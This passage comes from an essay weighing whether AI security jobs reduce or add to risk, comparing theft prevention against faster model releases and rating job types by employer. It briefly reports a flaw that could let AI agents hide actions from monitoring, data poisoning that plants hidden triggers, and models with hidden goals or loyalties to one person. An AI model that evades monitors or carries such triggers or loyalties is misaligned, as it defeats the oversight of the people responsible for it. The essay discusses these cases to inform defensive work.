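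Still, one engineer may have no effect on the training run's date. The company also wanted better monitoring and stronger evidence that the models would behave. Suppose the secure systems will be ready on day 21 and the evidence on day 18. An engineer who finishes the systems half a day early moves the training run up by half a day. If the evidence won't be ready until day 25, the engineer doesn't change the date, and the company just has secure systems a little sooner.

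### Would the company really wait?

Better security speeds up a company only if the company would otherwise have waited. If it would have gone ahead anyway, the extra security makes the model safer but doesn't make it arrive sooner. A security hire is therefore more likely to speed up a company with a strict framework than one with a weak framework.

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that such conditions can bind a company, since they delayed its most important model. But they came during a public scandal about its models' behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much they were due to the framework rather than embarrassment. OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in a pilot review of the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions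 from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic's framework is an earlier and less reassuring case. Its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger protection for more capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model that had passed the relevant threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in his *Quick takes* that Anthropic had loosened the security requirement on May 14, about a week before it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

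According to Greenblatt, the company no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called this a minor revision. According to its summary, ASL-3 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Greenblatt thought the change might be large, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access. If most technical staff had it, the company would also be less safe from criminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. The old requirement also let employees judge their company's security by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Under the new one, an employee who could steal them would have no clear violation to report.

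Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic had failed to meet its old standard, though he accepted that it might have complied, for instance by using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. He added that other companies' security commitments were worse.

Owen Cotton-Barratt partly defended Anthropic in a reply. He argued that a company with a poor early understanding of a risk may learn more as the deadline approaches, and could then reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a convenient excuse, which he considered a good reason to prefer alternatives to voluntary policies. Greenblatt answered that people need time to object before a company weakens a rule it is about to apply. Cotton-Barratt was sympathetic and suggested a period for public comment.

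Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the case shows that a company can change its security standard instead of waiting to meet it. A few more good engineers in early 2025 might have let Anthropic keep the old standard. In that case, they would have improved its security without speeding up the release of Opus 4.

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, whether the company must wait depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Other commitments are meant to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are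 following them too. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Better security is therefore most likely to bring forward an Anthropic model when the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are being equally careful. Those are also the situations in which it could most easily take extra time for safety work.

### Comparing the theft prevented with the time gained

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a new hire reduces the chance of a damaging theft by 0.02 percentage points and brings a stronger model forward by 0.1 day. These would be the averages for a team of 200 people who together reduced the chance of theft by four points and shortened a pause by 20 days. If H is the harm of the theft and D is the harm of getting the stronger model one day sooner, the value of the hire is

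0.0002 × H − 0.1 × D.

The hire does net harm if one day's acceleration (D) does more than 0.2% as much harm as the theft (H).

Whether a day's acceleration does that much harm depends on what people would do with the time. Suppose another 30 days of preparation would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, or 0.01 points a day. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the theft, a day's acceleration does 0.1% as much harm as the theft, and the hire is good. If the catastrophe would be 40 times as bad, the acceleration does 0.4% as much harm, and the hire is harmful.

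The harm of a day's acceleration could also be much smaller. If a rival is about to release an equally good model, the world loses little preparation time when one company moves a bit faster (unless the rival then hurries too). A stronger model also does some good, for example by helping defenders find software flaws. If the hire's new rules delay researchers by more time than they cut from any pause, the model arrives later and the sign of the second term changes.

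The table sets the harm of the theft at 100,000 units. The last column shows the result if the runner-up would have had 90% of the hire's effect on both theft and timing.

| Harm of one day's acceleration, compared with the theft | Effect of the hire on timing | Value if the post would stay empty | Value if the runner-up would do 90% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 day sooner | +10 | +1 |
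| 0.2% | 0.1 day sooner | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 0.1 day sooner | −20 | −2 |
| 0.4% | 0.1 day later | +60 | +6 |

Replaceability makes every value in the last column ten times smaller, but never turns a good job into a bad one or the reverse. The earlier formula for the value of a job, V(s) = h × S(s) + c(s), can suggest otherwise, because its example kept the harm from faster releases at 0.3 units however good the next candidate was. That is correct only if the next candidate would not have sped up the releases. If both people would speed them up about as much, the harm shrinks along with the benefit.

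The sign can change if the hire and the runner-up would act differently. Suppose a day's acceleration is 0.4% as bad as the theft, so the hire is worth 20 − 40 = −20 units. If the runner-up would speed up the company just as much but reduce the chance of theft by only 0.015 points, the runner-up is worth 15 − 40 = −25. Taking the job then improves matters by 5 units, although leaving the post empty would be better still. A hire who is no better than the runner-up at preventing theft, but who gets models past the company's security conditions faster, would make things worse. If they brought the model forward by 0.15 day, they would be worth 20 − 60 = −40, which is 20 units worse than a runner-up with the original figures.

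People can easily misuse the argument that somebody worse would otherwise take a harmful job. It works only if the company would fill the post anyway. In the example, accepting is 5 units better than leaving the job to the runner-up, but 20 units worse than leaving it empty. Accepting is therefore good on average only if the company has more than an 80% chance of finding someone else. A shortage of candidates makes a good security job more valuable, but it also weakens this argument for taking a harmful one, because the post is more likely to stay empty.

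## Which security jobs are least likely to do harm?

Some security jobs do good at almost any AI developer, while others become harmful if the employer is careless or its leaders want power. The table gives ratings for seven kinds of work at four kinds of developer. "Good" means an extra person doing the work probably makes the world safer, and "bad" means they probably make it more dangerous. For work done outside AI developers, the columns describe the developer that uses the results.

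| Work | Careful developer with a lead | Reckless developer with a lead | Developer level with its rivals | Developer whose leaders seek power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Good | Unclear | Good | Bad |
| Integrity work | Good | Good | Good | Unclear |
| Insider risk | Good | Unclear | Good | Bad |
| Defence against distillation | Good | Unclear | Unclear | Bad |
| Testing models' hacking ability | Good | Bad | Unclear | Bad |
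| Hardware and verification | Good | Good | Good | Unclear |
| Research or standards outside the developers | Good | Good | Good | Unclear |

Of the seven jobs, integrity work, hardware and verification, and outside research are never clearly bad. All seven are good at a careful developer with a lead, because it would spend the time it gains on safety. None is clearly good at a developer whose leaders seek power, so none is robustly positive for someone who thinks there is a serious chance of working for one.

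### How the employer changes the answer

80,000 Hours guessed that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. There is a good argument for this even at a reckless developer, since the theft of its model would not make it more careful and would give a second dangerous actor a copy. But if the company must improve its security before it can build a stronger model, a good security engineer removes the only obstacle to building it.

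If the leaders seek power, theft might do some good. In the earlier invented example, a theft had a 25% chance of stopping a power-seeking owner and otherwise left the world with two dangerous owners. With those figures, preventing theft does harm only if stopping the first owner is worth more than three times the damage a second would do, which people could reasonably dispute. However, security staff also help the company meet the conditions for building stronger models and win governments' trust. Both bring the leaders closer to power, so the table marks this job as bad.

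Whether insider-risk work does harm depends on whom the staff are looking for. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. A court filing says that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If the charges are true, the case shows why developers need insider-risk staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers have also begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to resist foreign spies. But staff who are good at finding spies can use the same skills to find whistleblowers.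 This is more likely to do harm at a reckless company, where employees have more to report, and at one whose leaders seek power, because they have the most to hide.

Defending against distillation could concentrate power more than defending against theft, because it may hold back companies that publish open-weight models. Delaying those companies is useful if the leading developer is careful, but if its leaders seek power, open-weight models are among the few things that stop them from having abilities nobody else has. When several developers have similarly capable models, a company blocked by one can query another, so this defense achieves little unless the developers share what they know about suspicious accounts.

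Tests of hacking ability are useful only if somebody acts on the results. A reckless developer may release the model anyway and use the results to decide what to train it on next. Testers also have to keep writing exercises that the best models can't yet do, and these are good training material too. Claude Mythos completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If rivals' models are equally capable, delaying a release because of a bad result gives defenders little extra time, although the result can still warn them. Leaders who seek power could use the tests to learn when a model is ready to break into their opponents' systems.

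Integrity work does good at more kinds of developer because customers need an untampered model whoever sells it. It is also easy to justify, since tampering with training data takes little effort. IAPS cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models did not need more documents, so a developer can't rely on the size of its training data for protection. IAPS doubts that developers will fund good defences for commercial reasons alone. If IAPS is right, a person who does this work is harder to replace.

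The hard case is a company whose leader wants the model to be loyal to them. The paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a frontier model already in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released model can defer to one person, though not that anyone planted the habit deliberately. Outsiders may struggle to find a loyalty that somebody has hidden. In an experiment described by Policy Gradients, a newsletter on AI policy, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Integrity staff at such a company therefore do the most good if they can give outside auditors full access, and may do little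 if they answer only to the leader.

Some hardware work, such as building tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights, protects the owner's lead, much like other weight security. Other hardware work produces equipment that lets an outsider confirm which code ran on which chips, which can restrain the owner. This second kind is especially useful when rivals are evenly matched, because each may be willing to slow down only if it can check that the others have. An applicant can usually find out which kind a job involves by asking who will be able to read the equipment's records.

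### Work that every developer can use

An engineer at an AI developer mostly protects that developer, but anyone can use a published standard or tool, such as the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as additions to a catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it still has to do.

Raising everyone's security a little can achieve as much as raising one company's a lot. Suppose five developers have equally good models, and a thief who tries each of them has a 20% chance of success every time. The chance that at least one loses its model is

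1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If five developers each have an independent 20% risk of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 67%. An engineer who halves the risk at one developer lowers that chance to 63%. A shared standard that cuts the risk at all five by only a tenth, from 20% to 18%, has about the same effect, but if only three adopt it, the chance is 65%. This favours work on shared standards when the developers' models are about equally advanced. When one developer is far ahead, its model is the one most worth stealing, and an engineer may do more by working there.

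Careless developers can use the standard too. They might spend the money they save on building more powerful models, and customers might trust them more than they deserve. But a careless developer probably wouldn't have spent much on security anyway, so cheaper security saves it little. The developers that save the most are those that would have paid the full price, and they are more likely to be careful. A model stolen from a careless developer is as dangerous as one stolen from a careful developer, so it seems better to let everybody use the standard.

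Leaders who seek power are a harder problem, because they get strong protection without having to let anyone inspect them. The SL5 draft borrows the US government's rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence, but it has the company's own chief security officer or site manager approve the building. This is convenient, but it provides no check on a dishonest company. Someone working on the standard could do a lot of good by adding a requirement for outside inspection.

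The security job least likely to do harm is therefore probably building integrity or verification tools that several developers use and outsiders run. Leaders who seek power would gain little from such tools and might find it harder to hide what they were doing.

People can do shared work while employed by a developer, and private work while employed elsewhere. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, as did Bloomfield, who now works at Anthropic. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would help to test its defences. Those researchers will work mainly on OpenAI's security.

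### What employers outside the developers need

80,000 Hours names several established employers besides the developers, including RAND, IAPS, the testing company Irregular, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It lists the SL5 Task Force among the smaller ones. Government jobs pay less, but some nonprofits match the salaries of other security jobs.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving looked for the most neglected problems in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, and chose five:

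- protecting the confidentiality and integrity of models
- controlling who is authorised to use powerful models, to prevent misuse
- verifying securely how people use computing power
- getting useful work from AI models that may not be trustworthy
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI models that run outside their developer's control.

Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow", so the figures are rough, but the field would be small even with several times as many people.

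A few researchers outside the developers have already influenced many companies. Chaver says that RAND's report on model weights became a voluntary industry standard and now appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IAPS was the first to publicly promote a way to verify an AI chip's location. The method later appeared in the US government's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

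These successes began with research organisations, which Chaver considers the most mature part of the field. The larger gap is in building what these organisations propose, because developers concentrate on urgent, short-term work and few other organisations can turn a proposal into something a developer could install. Chaver most wants experienced security engineers, people who know AI hardware and infrastructure, people who can write standards, and founders.

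The main risk of doing security work outside a developer is that nobody uses it. A developer can start using its own engineer's design within weeks, but may ignore a nonprofit's. Chaver therefore suggests that outside groups get advice from people who know how the developers work, and praises the SL5 Task Force for asking both developers and national security specialists what they would adopt.

*AI Security Priorities* draws on more than 20 experts, who helped to choose the most important and most cost-effective projects. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as most important, followed by systems for sharing information about threats and incidents. The most cost-effective project was an open collection of trusted tools and guidance, followed by specifications for the most demanding kind of red-teaming. Sharing information and managing the risks of AI agents were in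 the top ten on both lists.

Some of these projects could do harm more easily than others. A library of security tools is hard to misuse, and companies can share reports of attacks without giving away their weights. A deterrence strategy is riskier because a rival might see a warning as a threat. The experts also put government background checks for staff with sensitive access among the ten most cost-effective projects. These checks would help keep spies out, but a government could use them to exclude its critics.

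Several people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits and could profit if others followed the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The scores came from a small group of 14 people at the main workshop and seven more who judged each project's difficulty. The exact ranking is therefore weak evidence. The agenda's overlap with Chaver's shortlist is more reassuring, since both include protecting weights and controlling AI agents.

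Chaver's first item covers integrity as well as confidentiality, whereas neither of the agenda's top-ten lists has an item specifically about tampering with models or secret loyalties. Audits and secure hardware would help with both problems, but the omission still fits IAPS's complaint that integrity gets too little attention.

Advisers also disagree about how promising it is to work on testing models' hacking ability. Chaver considers this work important but already well supplied with money and people. In the *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, experts scored it about 19 out of 25, among the more promising areas. But that score was importance multiplied by ease of progress, and did not account for how many people already work on the problem. Both views could be right, since the work may be valuable even if an extra tester adds little.

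### Do safety research and policy jobs turn to harm more easily?

Safety research can probably cause harm more easily than integrity or verification work. A method that makes a model obey its owner works just as well for a bad owner, which *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the "bad principal problem". The paper also describes a "dangerous valley", in which a model is safe enough for a company to release but still dangerous. It suggests strong security around model weights as one remedy, so that reckless groups can't steal and use them.

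80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of answers from 11 experts, gives similar reasons for caution. One expert pointed out that even a pure gain in safety can do harm if it hides evidence of a later problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Security can also encourage a release, as OpenAI's pauses suggest. But safety methods often make a model more useful, and any developer can use them once researchers publish them, whereas securing one company's servers does not pass that security on to other developers.

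Policy jobs vary more in how much harm they risk. A good law can bind every developer, including those whose leaders would never hire a cautious security engineer, but so can a bad one, which may be hard to repeal. People in AI policy disagree even about which intermediate goals would help. An adviser who drafts a rule requiring outside audits is fairly unlikely to do harm, but one who helps put all advanced AI under a single official could do far more damage than almost any engineer.

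### Signs that should change a worker's mind

An applicant often can't tell which column of the table an employer belongs in, and the employer may change. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers in July 2026. For governance and accountability, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and DeepSeek an F. These grades are a useful start, but the institute's reviewers found that even the best performers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as had Meta, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

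Applicants can learn more by asking about particular decisions:

- When did the security team last delay a product, and who could have overruled it?
- Whom does the head of security report to, and can that person dismiss them alone?
- Which outsiders know what the company's best unreleased models can do?
- Do the rules on access and two-person approval apply to the chief executive?
- Who approves an investigation into a leak, and what happens if the leak was about safety?
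- Has the company ever relaxed a security requirement shortly before it had to meet it?

AsiaOne reports that a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August this executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, which a less powerful manager might not have been able to do. But the same person may also have to decide whether a security problem should delay a product. Former employees said they had warned leaders and the board about poor security for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. An applicant should ask what happened the last time security conflicted with a launch date.

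Disclosure is a good sign because it is hard to fake. A company that lets independent evaluators study its internal models risks them finding something embarrassing. There may be a good reason to hide a model's existence from the company's own board or the authorities for a few days, but hardly for months.

The clearest warning sign is leak control that targets people who raise safety concerns. Insider-risk staff should ask for a written rule that they won't try to identify who made a legally protected report. If a manager refuses, or orders such a search anyway, the job has probably become harmful, even if the same team also catches spies. It is nearly as serious if executives are exempt from the controls on changing a model, because that leaves open the easiest way to give the model a secret loyalty.

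Before starting a job, people should write down what would make them leave. Two of the experts in 80,000 Hours' collection warned that employees' views change to match those of the people around them. One of them could imagine a person deciding the risk is overblown without hearing an argument that they would have accepted at the start. 80,000 Hours suggests staying in touch with people outside the company who worry about AI risk. In its 2023 review of jobs at leading developers, it also recommends having enough savings to live on for at least 6 to 12 months, so that a person can afford to resign.

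Resigning is a limited safeguard because the defences an engineer built stay in place after they leave. Engineers therefore do better to ask for outside audits and independent logs early, while the leaders still want to look trustworthy, than to rely on resigning later.

### Choosing between two offers

Suppose an engineer with ten years of experience in cloud security has two job offers. One is to protect model weights at a frontier developer. The other is at a nonprofit that builds tools outside auditors can use to check how developers train their models. The engineer isn't sure what sort of company the developer is or will become, and guesses how much good each job would do if nobody else took it. The guesses for the nonprofit job allow for a 50% chance that no developer adopts the tools.

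| Kind of developer | Probability | Value of the developer job | Value of the nonprofit job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a lead | 35% | +10 | +2.5 |
| Reckless, with a lead | 25% | +2 | +1.5 |
| Level with its rivals | 30% | +4 | +3 |
| Leaders seek power | 10% | −20 | +0.5 |
| **Average** | | **+3.2** | **+2.2** |

The developer job is better on average, but it has a one-in-ten chance of doing serious harm. The nonprofit job does some good in every case. If the engineer raised the estimated chance that the developer's leaders seek power from 10% to 14%, and lowered the chance that the company is careful by the same amount, the nonprofit job would be slightly better on average too.

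The engineer then considers who else would take each job. The developer pays well and has many applicants, so its second choice might do 80% as much as the engineer, who would then add only 0.64 units. The nonprofit has fewer experienced applicants. If its second choice would do half as much, the engineer would add 1.1 units there. On these estimates, the nonprofit job is now better on both measures.

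Good answers to the questions above could improve the developer job. Suppose the engineer is confident of noticing a change for the worse and resigning, which would halve the harm if the leaders seek power. The job's average rises to 4.2 units, but the engineer still adds only 0.84 because the developer's second choice is the same. A rare skill would make a bigger difference. If the engineer specialized in defending AI chips and the second choice could do only half as much, the engineer would add 1.6 units even without planning to resign, and the developer job would be better on average.

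This engineer has no such skill and should probably join the nonprofit. The one good reason to work at the developer first is that, in Chaver's view, security experience there makes later research and policy work much stronger. The engineer could spend two years at the developer and then move to work that every developer can use. That plan depends on leaving, so they should set a leaving date before they start and tell somebody outside the company.
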